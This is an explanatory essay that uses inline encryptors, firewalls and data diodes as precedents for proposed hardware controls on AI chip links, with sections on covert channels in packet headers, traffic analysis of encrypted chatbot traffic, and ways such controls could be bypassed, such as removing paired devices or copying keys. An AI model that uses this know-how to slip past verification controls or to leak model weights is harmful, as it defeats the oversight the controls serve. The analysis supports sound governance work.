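# Inline encryptors, firewalls and data diodes as precedents for controls on AI chip links

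## What is an inline security device, and why compare AI chip controls with one?

An inline security device, also called a "bump in the wire", is a separate piece of hardware that sits in a communication link so that all traffic on the link passes through it. Armies, banks, power companies and ordinary offices use such devices to enforce rules about traffic, such as letting only encrypted data leave a building or preventing commands from the internet from reaching a turbine. In recent years, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance have proposed similar hardware for the links of AI chips, where it would record or limit what the chips do, possibly on behalf of a regulator or a foreign government. These controls are mostly still proposals. Inline security devices have been in use for decades, and their record is the closest thing to field evidence of how the AI chip controls would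 perform.

*Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* (Kent and Seo, 2005) gives the standard description of a "bump in the wire". It defines the architecture of IPsec, a public standard for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic, and lists three places to put the protection. The first is the computer's own networking software, which requires access to the source code. The second is a layer just beneath that software, above the drivers of the network hardware. This "bump in the stack" leaves the original code unchanged, so it suits old systems. The third, the bump in the wire, is a dedicated processor on the cable. The document describes such processors as common in military systems and present in some commercial ones. The device usually has its own network address and can serve a single computer or a whole network behind a router.

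Protection inside the endpoint has more context, because software on the computer can identify the user and program that produced a message, while a box on the cable receives only the traffic. The box's advantage is independence from the endpoint. Kent and Seo warned that flaws in an operating system, poor sources of random numbers and sloppy management can all weaken IPsec. With a separate box, protection no longer depends on the endpoint's operating system, though it does depend on the box's own software. The box also requires no change to the endpoint, so an owner can add it to equipment that somebody else designed and will not open up.

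### Encryptors, firewalls and diodes

An IPsec device has a protected ("red") side, which carries plaintext, and an unprotected ("black") side, which carries ciphertext. Networks divide data into small units called packets. The device compares each packet's header fields, such as addresses, with a table of policies, then encrypts or authenticates the packet, discards it, or lets it through without IPsec protection. One device can therefore serve as both an inline encryptor and a firewall.

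An encryptor enforces the policy that secret data leaves the red side only as ciphertext. The organization that owns the secrets installs encryptors, normally in pairs, with one at each end of a line it does not trust.

A firewall enforces rules about which traffic may cross a network boundary. Simple firewalls check addresses and types of service, and more elaborate ones also examine the traffic's content. A network's owner installs one where the network meets the internet, or between two departments whose traffic should be kept separate.

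A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data flow in one direction only. A common design has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with no path back. The installer chooses the direction based on what needs protecting. An intelligence agency can let files enter a classified network while preventing any data from leaving, and a power company can send readings out of a plant while blocking commands from outside.

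Neither a data diode nor an inline encryptor has to interpret the data it carries. A firewall has to interpret it at least a little to apply rules about addresses and services, and most of the AI proposals would require much more interpretation than that.

### The links of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers of large models run thousands of these chips together, so data continually moves on and off each chip over several kinds of link.

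The host interface connects the accelerator to the server's CPU, which loads programs onto the accelerator and sends it data. The interface usually follows the PCIe standard, which also connects network cards and storage drives in most servers.

Scale-up links join nearby accelerators into a unit that programmers can treat almost as one large chip. Nvidia's version, NVLink, connects the 72 accelerators in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Scale-up links are much faster than any other links that leave the chip.

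Data going farther away passes through a network card and onto scale-out links, which run through switches to other servers in the data center. NVIDIA says that in the Vera Rubin rack, ConnectX-9 cards carry customers' workloads over the scale-out network, while a separate processor, BlueField-4, runs the services that connect, secure and manage each server.

Finally, the data center connects to the outside world. Network engineers call traffic over this connection north-south and traffic that stays inside the data center east-west. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route of a customer's request. The encrypted request reaches a backbone router at the data center's boundary, a gateway inside the facility decrypts it, and the internal network carries it to a server. The answer takes the same route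 in reverse.

The choice of link determines what a control can detect. East-west links carry tensors, the arrays of numbers that the chips compute with, so a device there could gather direct evidence of the computation. A device on the outside connection has far fewer cables to cover, but it captures only the data that enters and leaves. Cankaya and colleagues, who propose a device there, concede that it would not directly prevent a secret computation, but would make the results hard to smuggle out.

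The general proposal is to put a monitor or a gate on one or more of these links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats network taps as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Devices vetted by both sides would intercept the data passing between chips, and analysts would look for discrepancies with the operator's declared uses. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would compute a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint, of all the data entering or leaving, so that an inspector could later demand the matching originals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) analyzes a blunter gate, a cap on the bandwidth between chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the flexHEG, an auditable "guarantee processor" inside a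 tamper-proof enclosure. It would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it could check what the chip does and optionally block it. None of this is close to routine use. In a December 2026 survey of the field, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, judged that the technical tools are not ready to deploy.

Governments could also put the control inside the chip. Choosing between that and a separate device resembles the choice Kent and Seo laid out for IPsec. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already contains counters for its NVLink and PCIe traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates reusing them as the cheapest way to meter AI computation but also the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can reach the counters and Nvidia's engineers made them for debugging. A separate device would not depend on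 those counters. The record of older inline devices can help show whether it would have weaknesses of its own.

### The reference monitor and five tests

Encryptors, diodes and flexHEGs work in very different ways, so comparing them requires a standard that applies to all of them. Computer security has had one since 1972. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on a new problem, which was how to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The Air Force's existing defenses kept outsiders away from the machine but did nothing about a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs.

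The panel recommended a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, a file or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do. The list amounts to a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation.

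- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, then those programs have become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard as the rest of it.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is no check at all.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system. "Verifiable" will do as a short name.

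Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III, to show how a system could fail them. The hardware resembled a reference monitor because it confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several teams had already broken in, so the system did not resist tampering either.

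Anderson also doubted that break-in exercises could prove a system secure, because a successful attack reveals a flaw but a failed one doesn't show that there are none. This is why the third requirement is for complete analysis, which is hard to achieve for any commercial product with a lot of software.

The concept carries over fairly well from the inside of a computer to a cable. The machines at the two ends take the place of the programs, and the packets between them take the place of the requests. "Always invoked" then means that the guarded link must be the only way out, because data could bypass the device through a forgotten second cable or a hidden radio. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that someone physically monitors the whole facility. The early flexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), sets out much the same requirements without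 citing Anderson. It calls for a check with "no technically viable means to bypass", even by sophisticated physical tampering, short of leaving the chip permanently inoperable.

The fit is poorer in two places. First, the same memo calls for the compliance processor to run general-purpose computation, so that officials can change the rules without changing the hardware. Each added capability leaves more to analyze, which works against Anderson's third requirement. Second, Anderson held that designers must build security into a system from the start and that retrofitting it has "little chance" of success, and a bump in the wire is a retrofit almost by definition. However, his objection concerned control over what happens inside a shared machine. A device on a link controls only what crosses the link, and it can do that without any cooperation from the machine, but it can't control a computation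 that never uses the link.

Anderson treated efficiency and reliability as secondary to the theory. He noted that efficiency becomes important once engineers turn the model into a design, and that a software check might be good enough for a simple query system while general use would need hardware. He also assumed that the hardware works properly or tolerates faults. For a device on a busy cable, both matters are essential. If the device is slower than the link, it slows everything behind it, and the operator comes under pressure to remove it or exempt some of the traffic. If it breaks, it may take down the link or let traffic through unchecked. The device must therefore meet two tests in addition to Anderson's three. It must keep up with the link, and it must stay in service.

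The designers of AI controls have accepted both. Cankaya and colleagues want their gateway to add as little delay as possible while handling millions of packets a second. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) have similar aims. Their design goals include minimal effect on the speed and delay of the links between chips, little loss of reliability, and few false alarms. They roughly guess that an AI developer would consider a cost increase of 1–2% a significant burden in typical conditions, rising to 5% where regulation requires the device and 20% with high-level backing. Supply could also be an obstacle. Cankaya cautions in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that researchers still have to establish whether manufacturers can produce enough taps with sufficient bandwidth on a realistic schedule.

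### Whose policy the device enforces

In every comparison, the old devices differ from the new proposals in who sets the policy and whom the device protects. In Kent and Seo's architecture, a user or system administrator writes the policy table, and the device protects the people who bought it. The same is true of the security hardware that AI data centers buy today. NVIDIA advertises BlueField as a processor in the data path that enforces policy inline, and the operator sets that policy. Albertson (2026) reports in *AI networking adds security* that NVIDIA's new Scale-In architecture, which runs on BlueField-4, is meant to isolate customers from one another and keep AI agents inside their sandboxes, both of which operators have good reason to want.

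A control on AI chips may serve someone other than the chips' owner. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules for a flexHEG, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Cankaya and colleagues describe a prover, who operates the hardware and makes claims about its use, and a verifier, who checks those claims. The prover suspects the verifier of stealing secrets, and the verifier suspects the prover of hiding work. Owners already face some milder obligations. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool, in order to keep advanced chips out of restricted countries. The tool is not an inline device.

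Anderson's malicious user had only an account on the machine. The reference monitor assumed adequate physical security, which the Air Force could be relied on to provide because it owned the computer. When a control is meant to restrict the owner, the suspected party also controls physical access to the machine.

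## How does a military link encryptor keep secret and public data apart?

Designers of military encryptors try to minimize the components that the red (plaintext) and black (ciphertext) sides share. These encryptors are among the oldest inline devices, and their designers have worried more about capable enemies than the designers of any other inline device. The most trusted are Type 1 encryptors, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) has certified for classified data.

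### One packet, from red to black

Manufacturers publish little about the internal design of Type 1 devices, but two public documents show the general layout. A Motorola patent, *Failsafe security system and method*, describes the traditional design as one processor for unencrypted data, a second for encrypted data, and an encryption unit between them. *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* (Weissman and Levin, 2011) gives a fuller account of a gateway from a project Weissman led. Management cut the funding before the gateway became a certified product. Weissman had earlier led security development for BLACKER, an encryption system that passed the NSA's most demanding evaluation.

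When a computer on a secret network sends a packet to a computer at another base, the packet enters the encryptor through the red interface, a socket that carries only plaintext. The red processor then needs a key for that destination. In Weissman and Levin's system, a central controller determines which pairs of computers may communicate and gives the gateways of each approved pair a unique session key. The cryptographic core encrypts the packet with that key and adds a code that lets the receiver detect any alteration. In the traditional design the core is a separate unit, while in Weissman and Levin's gateway the red side encrypts the packet and writes the ciphertext to a memory buffer on the black side. The black processor then adds the headers that public routers need to the ciphertext and sends it out through the black interface. The encryptor at the other base reverses these steps.

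This arrangement limits the harm an attacker can do by taking over the software most exposed to the outside. The black processor has to handle whatever arrives from the public network, but it never handles plaintext. An attacker who took it over could block or misdirect traffic but could read only ciphertext.

The separation interferes with ordinary networking. Weissman and Levin at first forgot about pings, the short messages that routers and computers exchange to check that a connection works. A public router has no key, so it can't ping a secret computer through the encryptor, and letting the secret computer answer unencrypted would break the security policy. The team thought for a while that this would stop the project. They solved it by putting networking software on both sides of the gateway. The black side answers the router with a generic reply and the red side does the same for the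 computer, so neither ping crosses the boundary.

Some designs let data cross unencrypted. The traditional layout in the Motorola patent has a third processor for this "clear bypass", with access to both sides. According to the patent, the system cannot withdraw a processor's access once granted, so after an error the bypass could reach red data at the wrong time. Motorola's remedy was to run the red, black and bypass functions on a single processor under Windows NT, with software gatekeepers between them and a controller that halts all three on any error. The halt is sensible, but the shared processor makes the design harder to verify and so worse by Anderson's third requirement. An inspector can check two separate processors partly by tracing the wiring, but with a shared one must trust the gatekeepers and probably much of the operating system.

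### Leaking wires and lost machines

Secret data can leak through the wiring even when red and black data have separate processors. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that vary with the data it handles, and those signals can also travel along a shared power line or ground connection. A red signal that couples onto a black cable can leave the building unencrypted. The US government calls the study and suppression of such leaks TEMPEST. To prevent them, red and black circuits have separate power and carefully isolated grounds.

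The separation rules also apply to the rest of the room. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-232A* calls for separate metal ducts for red signals, red power, black signals and black power, with another for unrelated wiring such as doorbells and fire alarms. Ducts that must cross should cross at right angles. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST* (2025), a page from a Defense Department checklist, sets a minimum gap of 5 cm between a red cable and certain black lines, including power lines and any that leave the controlled area. The minimum rises to 15 cm where the cables run in parallel for more than 30 meters. Neither gap is needed where metal conduit is used.

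An encryptor can also fail in a way that sends plaintext out of the black side, so designers add self-tests and alarms. The KY-100, a voice encryptor, tests itself whenever the crew turns it on (Army helicopter manual *TM 1-1520-240-10*). The KY-75, a similar device, sounds a steady tone if the operator selects a memory slot that holds no key (Army aviation manual *TM 55-1510-220-10*). Cryptographic modules commonly block all output during a self-test and after a fatal error.

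The remaining safeguards are for devices that fall into the wrong hands. Erasing the keys, which the military calls zeroizing, leaves a captured device unable to read past or future traffic. General Dynamics' *TACLANE-Nano Encryptor (KG-175N)* describes a version for unattended equipment that also erases the algorithms. For everyday storage, the operator can remove a TACLANE-FLEX's ignition key, which makes the device unusable and unclassified, according to NATO's *TACLANE FLEX (KG-175F)*.

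Weissman and Levin's gateways originally received their first keys over the network, on the assumption that nobody else would be connected yet. Their own testers broke in and found that an attacker could log on during that period and capture the keys. Weissman and Levin then added an ignition key, a memory card that each computer needed to join the network.

### From whole lines to packets to frames

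The early bulk encryptors, such as those in the NSA's KG series and the later, more compact KIV series, encrypted everything on a line between two points. An eavesdropper could see that the line existed and how fast it ran. If the encryptors also filled idle periods with encrypted padding, the eavesdropper could not tell when anyone was sending. But routers could not read the encrypted traffic either, so every line needed its own pair of encryptors, and any router along the way had to sit in a secure room, on the red side.

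HAIPE is the NSA's specification for encryptors that protect Internet Protocol (IP) traffic. A HAIPE device encrypts each packet separately and gives it a new outer header, so the ciphertext can cross any ordinary IP network. Anyone on the black (encrypted) side can still read the addresses on the outer header and observe the size and timing of packets. The TACLANE-Nano, a HAIPE encryptor, conceals the original addresses from the red (unencrypted) side, but it copies a few header fields across unencrypted so that the network can prioritize traffic and manage congestion. Engineers call a deliberate path like this a designed bypass.

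The newest devices work one layer lower, on Ethernet frames, the units that carry packets over a local network or a leased line. The NSA's specification for them, the Ethernet Data Encryption Cryptographic Interoperability Specification (EDE-CIS), builds on MACsec, the public standard for encrypting Ethernet. Chipmakers now also build MACsec into network chips. Standard MACsec encrypts the whole internet packet, including its addresses, but leaves the frame's hardware addresses and a short security tag readable. Some devices also disguise the pattern of traffic.

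Ethernet encryption is appealing partly because it is more efficient than HAIPE, which adds a large header to each packet, a proportionally greater overhead for small packets. Shephard Media's *KG-350 encryptor Type-1 certified* reported Raytheon's claim that Ethernet encryption increased throughput by up to 45%, made when the NSA certified the company's KG-350, an earlier Ethernet encryptor. However, an Ethernet encryptor needs an Ethernet connection to its partner, while HAIPE traffic can take any route across the internet.

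### How fast Type 1 encryptors run

Manufacturers quote either a link's speed in each direction or the sum of both directions. A link that carries 100 Gb/s each way at once may therefore be listed as "100 Gb/s full-duplex" or "200 Gb/s aggregate".

| Device | Each way | Aggregate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-Classic | 10 Mb/s | 20 Mb/s | On the market in 2000 |
| TACLANE-10G | 10 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s | Certified by April 2015 |
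| KG-142 | 100 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | Certified and fielded |
| TACLANE-ES10 | 10 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s | Certified by October 2023 |
| TACLANE-ES100, one module | 100 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | Certification unconfirmed |
| TACLANE-ES400, two modules | 800 Gb/s | 1.6 Tb/s | Contracted in 2022; certification unconfirmed |

The first TACLANE reached the market in 2000, according to General Dynamics' *TACLANE Portfolio Grows as the Threat Evolves* (2024). General Dynamics gives its speed as 10 Mb/s each way, though jproc.ca's *KG-175 (Taclane)*, a hobbyist's history that draws on Navy and company documents, gives a design rate of 4 Mb/s for internet traffic. It cost $9,950 in January 2003, and 20,000 were in the field by that March. In April 2015 General Dynamics announced that the NSA had certified the TACLANE-10G, which is a thousand times as fast as the company's figure for the first model, according to Shephard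 Media's *NSA certifies General Dynamics' Taclane-10G encryptor* (2015).

The fastest device with a clear public claim to certification is Viasat's KG-142. Viasat's page, *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)*, describes it as Type 1 certified, fielded, and capable of 200 Gb/s aggregate throughput. The page calls it both compliant with EDE-CIS and "software upgradeable" to it, so it is unclear which units meet the specification today.

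In May 2022 the NSA hired General Dynamics to develop a "certifiable" 400 Gb/s encryptor. Its chassis holds two ES400 modules, each handling 400 Gb/s in each direction, for the advertised total of 1.6 Tb/s. The company said this was more than eight times faster than any certified encryptor of the time, which would mean none exceeded about 200 Gb/s in total across both directions.

Certification has come more slowly than the announcements. General Dynamics' *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* announced NSA approval for the smallest of the new models and said the ES100 and ES400 would "soon follow". The company's *High Assurance Encryptor Manufacturer Announces Unique KMI-Enabled Product Offering* (2024) described the ES100 and the chassis as still in development. Its current product page, *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions*, calls both modules "compliant" with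 EDE-CIS, a weaker claim than certified. Its *Compare TACLANE Encryptors* describes the whole portfolio as certified but gives no certification for individual models. Public sources therefore support a certified speed of 100 Gb/s each way but do not confirm 400 Gb/s.

The TACLANE-10G draws 210 watts, while the ES10 draws 22 watts to handle the same 10 Gb/s of Ethernet traffic. A chassis with two ES400 modules draws 640 watts.

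### Stolen keys and a captured ship

The best-documented defeats of American encryptors came from insiders selling keys, not from a broken cipher or a leak across the red/black boundary. In October 1967 John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, took the next month's settings for the KL-47, a rotor-based cipher machine, to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (USNI News, 2014) recounts that in early January 1968 he delivered a list of keys for the KW-7, the teletype encryptor that US forces used most widely.

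Later that month, North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship with two KW-7s on board. The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cryptographic equipment. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) describes them using sledgehammers and a fire axe in a room too crowded to swing either properly. They knocked components off circuit boards and left them on the deck. They started on the second KW-7 only after the North Koreans had boarded, and by then they could not find a hammer to finish destroying it. One crewman thought the machine could work again if a single part were replaced.

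The ship also carried four KG-14 key generators but no keys to run them, and it still held the keys for November and December 1967, which the crew should already have destroyed. The Navy had mailed an authorization to destroy them, but the post office returned it as undeliverable. Officials in Washington assumed that the crew had destroyed the keys anyway, under the standing rules, and learned otherwise only when the crew came home eleven months later.

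The day after the seizure, the NSA ordered users to stop using the captured January keys, and it replaced the later ones. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) called the threat from the captured machines "minimal", because the designers had assumed that an enemy would know how they worked. This is sound cryptographic practice, but it means that security depends on the keys. The report added that knowledge of the machines would greatly help anyone who obtained keys by clandestine means, but the NSA did not know that Walker had already been selling keys for well over a year.

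North Korea flew almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship, to Moscow within two days of the capture. According to USNI News, the Soviets could then read American naval traffic until the United States replaced the whole system. How much they read is hard to establish. Walker later claimed he had mostly supplied expired keys, though few commentators believe him. Expired keys would still have decrypted any messages the Soviets had recorded.

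The spying ended in 1985 because Walker's former wife had gone to the FBI. By then he had recruited a friend, his brother and his son. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reprints the abstract of a thesis by Laura Heath, an Army major, on how one sailor could compromise the system that carried the Navy's operational orders to its ships. Heath concluded that too many people had access to the keys and that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying "even in theory". An audit of paper key lists can confirm that every sheet is in the safe, but it cannot detect whether someone has photographed one.

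Replacing the KW-7 sooner would have limited the damage. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Decade of the Spy* reports that the services assumed captured machines were useless without keys, and that they rejected an NSA plan to downgrade the KW-7 because they doubted its successor would arrive on time. The KW-7 went on carrying top secret messages. Modern encryptors solve part of the problem by receiving keys electronically over the network, which leaves no printed list to photograph, but the people who run the key system still have to be trustworthy.

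### Red and black on an AI chip

For a control on AI chips, the red side would be the accelerators and the tensors passing between them, since these reveal the operator's model and its customers' data. This is true even when the control serves a foreign verifier, because the operator fears that the verifier will steal them. The verifier's own equipment belongs on the black side, so the check has to happen on the red side and send only a small result across. Cankaya and colleagues' proposed gateway fits this pattern, with a hash in place of ciphertext.

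Both parties must then trust whatever reads red data and writes to the black side, together with its keys. If it works, the operator needn't trust the cables, switches and storage beyond it, just as an army needn't trust the public internet. Weissman and Levin designed their system to limit trust in the same way, so that only the secret computers and the red side of each gateway handled unencrypted classified data.

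The analogy is weaker when the goal is to restrict what the red side does. An encryptor doesn't interpret its traffic, so it would encrypt the data of a forbidden training run like any other data.

An encryptor could still restrict who communicates with whom. Weissman and Levin's controller enforces its policy by giving keys only to approved pairs, without reading their messages. A verifier could in principle limit how many accelerators work together by controlling the keys between them, also without reading their data. Two weaknesses follow from the military record. Encryptors work in pairs, so an operator who owns both ends could remove both boxes and join the cables, unless the chips rejected unencrypted traffic or somebody watched the wiring. Staff who could copy the keys would have the access Walker had, but with their employer's approval, so the keys would have to stay inside hardware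 that the staff cannot read.

Even the small trusted component takes a lot of work to get right. Weissman and Levin's gateways enforced a simple policy about which computers could exchange messages, yet the project took seven years. Weissman and Levin note that even a system this simple can need hundreds of pages of formal specification. A component that had to recognize a training run from its tensors would need more code, and its specification would be much vaguer.

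## What information still escapes through an inline encryptor?

An inline encryptor hides the contents of traffic, but information still escapes through the bypass built into its design and through the size, timing and volume of the packets. The bypass is hard to avoid on a routed network, because routers need each packet's destination to forward it and its priority to order traffic when a link is crowded.

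### The censor on the bypass

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, describes an inline encryptor called a "secure network front end". It has the usual red component, encryption unit and black component, plus a bypass that connects red to black directly so that they can exchange packet headers. (The "clear bypass" in Motorola's *Failsafe security system and method* is something else, a mode in which the system handles whole messages unencrypted.)

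Plaintext is kept off the network mainly by putting the components in separate boxes connected by a few fixed wires. The weak point is the red component, which holds all the plaintext and has a direct line, the bypass, to the black side. Rushby considered its software too large and complex to verify. If a bug or malicious code sent user data down the bypass, even a strong cipher would not protect it.

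Rushby put a "censor" in the bypass, which applies rigid checks to each message and passes only those that look like legitimate protocol exchanges. Because the encryption unit is trusted hardware, the censor is the only software whose failure could expose the data. This design does well on Anderson's third requirement, because inspectors can check one small program instead of all the networking code on the red side. But the rate at which secrets can leak through the bypass depends entirely on how strict the censor is.

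Checking a header's form cannot show why the red side chose a particular valid value. A "high priority" mark is valid whether the packet is urgent or the mark stands for part of a secret. Rushby therefore claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce illicit communication to "an acceptable level".

Checking what a message means takes far more work. Rushby's example is the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages to the more classified system passed freely, but a human "Security Watch Officer" had to read each message going the other way and decide whether to release it. Even with a person making that decision, verifying the Guard's trusted software took much more effort than its developers had planned.

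### Priority and congestion marks

Engineers handled the same problem on the public internet with IPsec. In its tunnel mode, as in HAIPE, the encryptor writes a new outer header for routers to read. Most of the difficulty comes from one byte of that header. Six of its bits, the Differentiated Services Code Point (DSCP), mark the packet's priority. The other two, Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), let a busy router signal congestion without dropping packets. Routers have to read these bits and sometimes change them, so IPsec cannot encrypt them or detect tampering with them.

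Kent and Seo specify how the encryptor fills in each field:

| Field of the original header | What the encryptor puts in the outer header | Bits exposed per packet |
|---|---|---|
| Priority (DSCP) | A copy, or a fixed value if the administrator prefers | Up to 6 |
| Congestion (ECN) | A copy | 2 |
| "Don't fragment" flag (IPv4) | A copy, or a fixed value | Up to 1 |
| Source and destination addresses | The addresses of the two tunnel endpoints | None directly |
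| Options and extension headers | Nothing | None |

Kent and Seo recognized that the copied priority bits form a covert channel, a way to signal through something not meant to carry data. They let local administrators decide whether the benefits of copying the bits justified leaving the channel open.

*Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification* (Briscoe, 2010) recounts how the rules changed for copying explicit congestion notification (ECN) marks to a tunnel's outer header. Earlier rules restricted the copying because a program inside a secure site could toggle the marks to signal to somebody outside. Kent and Seo reversed this for IPsec in 2005, judging a leak of two bits per packet to be a manageable risk. Ordinary tunnels, which encrypt nothing, still blocked the channel, while IPsec tunnels left it open. Briscoe's standard removed the inconsistency by making every tunnel copy the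 field.

Briscoe called the goals of IPsec and ECN "mutually incompatible". ECN is designed to carry information from routers on the open network to the computers at the ends, and an encryptor may be intended to prevent that. The standards bodies compromised because losing congestion signals could seriously harm service for everyone on the network. A security reviewer at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, gave the same explanation, saying that the benefits outweighed the risk of a small covert channel.

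The channel's capacity depends on the speed of the link. A 1,250-byte packet contains 10,000 bits, so a 100 Gb/s link carries 10 million such packets a second. If the red side can choose all six priority bits freely, it can signal at 60 Mb/s. If the encryptor also copies the two ECN bits, the total rises to 80 Mb/s. That is less than 0.1% of the link's capacity, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would leak through the priority field alone in about 37 hours.

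These figures are upper limits. Real congestion adds noise to the ECN bits, routers may rewrite priorities, and a large number of unusual marks would be easy to notice. A censor could also shrink the channel from 60 Mb/s to 20 Mb/s by allowing only four priority values. If it also let each stream of traffic change priority only once a second, each stream could signal only two bits per second. The model would then be safe for practical purposes, but a single stream could still leak a 256-bit encryption key in about two minutes.

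Setting the priority field to a constant closes that channel completely, but the black side then treats urgent and routine traffic alike. The standards are unclear about whether copying the field is the default. Briscoe reads Kent and Seo as making "don't copy" the default, but Kent and Seo's tables list the field as copied. An operator would have to check how each device is configured.

### What packet sizes and timing reveal

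Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the pattern of messages without reading them. Unlike a covert channel, it needs no accomplice on the red side. A tunnel between two gateways hides which computers behind them are communicating, and Kent and Seo note that it hides this better when many users share the tunnel. But anyone watching can still identify the gateways and count and measure the packets.

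Encrypted voice calls provided an early demonstration that packet sizes can leak information about what is said. An internet call typically sends a packet every 20 milliseconds. To save bandwidth, some encoders use more bits for sounds that are harder to represent, so a vowel produces a larger packet than an "s" or an "f". The usual encryption for such calls doesn't change the packets' relative sizes, so the sequence of sizes roughly tracks the sounds.

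*Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic* (Wright, Ballard and colleagues, 2007) tested whether packet sizes were enough to identify the language of a call. The team played recordings of 2,066 native speakers of 21 languages over an internet phone connection and logged the packet sizes. Their classifier counted how often each run of three consecutive sizes occurred and compared the counts with a profile of each language. An initial version picked the right language 16.3% of the time, against 4.8% for random guessing, and their best result was 66%. With only two languages to choose between, the best result was 86.6%.

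A year later the same group looked for particular phrases in encrypted calls. In *Spot me if you can*, Wright, Ballard and colleagues used a pronunciation dictionary to break a phrase into its basic sounds, then predicted the packet sizes those sounds would produce. They searched for that sequence with a statistical method that biologists use to find related proteins. The eavesdropper needed no recording of the speaker or the phrase. Average accuracy was 50%, and for some phrases it exceeded 90%. The test material for a later version contained more than 2,000 phrases from 630 speakers, according to the abstract that Schneier (2011) reprinted in *Detecting Words and Phrases in Encrypted VoIP Calls*.

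Encrypted chatbot traffic leaks information in a similar way. Most chatbots send each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. The usual web encryption, TLS, adds a constant amount to the size of each message, so longer tokens make larger packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use packet sizes to identify a conversation's topic.

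The researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They recorded only packet sizes and the time between packets. Then they trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for the test.

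McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, on which a perfect classifier gets 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives all 17 scores as above 98%, but only 12 are that high in its table. For the least exposed model, a small one from Amazon, the best score was 71.2%. Packet size alone was enough for most models.

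The paper's most alarming result is less certain. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, an eavesdropper could catch at least 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. For eight of those models, the figure was 50%. But for several others, catching 50% reduced the projected share of flagged conversations that were on topic from 100% straight to 10.5%. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 background conversations would produce that drop. A test of that size can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one in several thousand, and when the topic is this rare, that difference determines whether most flagged conversations are false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively. However, their classifiers kept improving with more data, and a government or an internet provider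 could collect far more than they did.

Methods that make a system faster can also leak information. Speculative decoding speeds up a chatbot by guessing several tokens ahead and having the main model check them together, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstract of a study that used those patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. When the model was set to give fairly predictable answers, accuracy exceeded 75% for all four decoding schemes. With more varied answers, it ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

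### What it costs to hide the pattern

The defense with the least overhead is to add a random amount of padding to each message. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted this after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. In a test on GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft, padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in batches of five and injecting fake packets had similar effects on OpenAI's version of the model, but the fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. These defenses were unusually weak for GPT-4o mini, and batching worked much better for most of the other models tested.

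Microsoft concluded that its padding made the attack too weak to be a practical risk. That may be right for an eavesdropper looking for one rare topic among millions of conversations, because even a small error rate would produce far more false hits than real ones. A score of 92.9% would be much less reassuring to someone already under suspicion, whose conversations an eavesdropper could study one by one.

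For stronger protection, an encryptor can make every packet the same size and send packets at a constant rate, with encrypted filler in idle periods, as on the early military lines. IPsec has supported padding and dummy packets for many years, and RFC 9347, an internet standard from 2023, defines an efficient way to send equal-sized packets at a constant rate. The encryptor packs several small packets into one outgoing packet, splits large packets across several, and fills any remaining space with padding.

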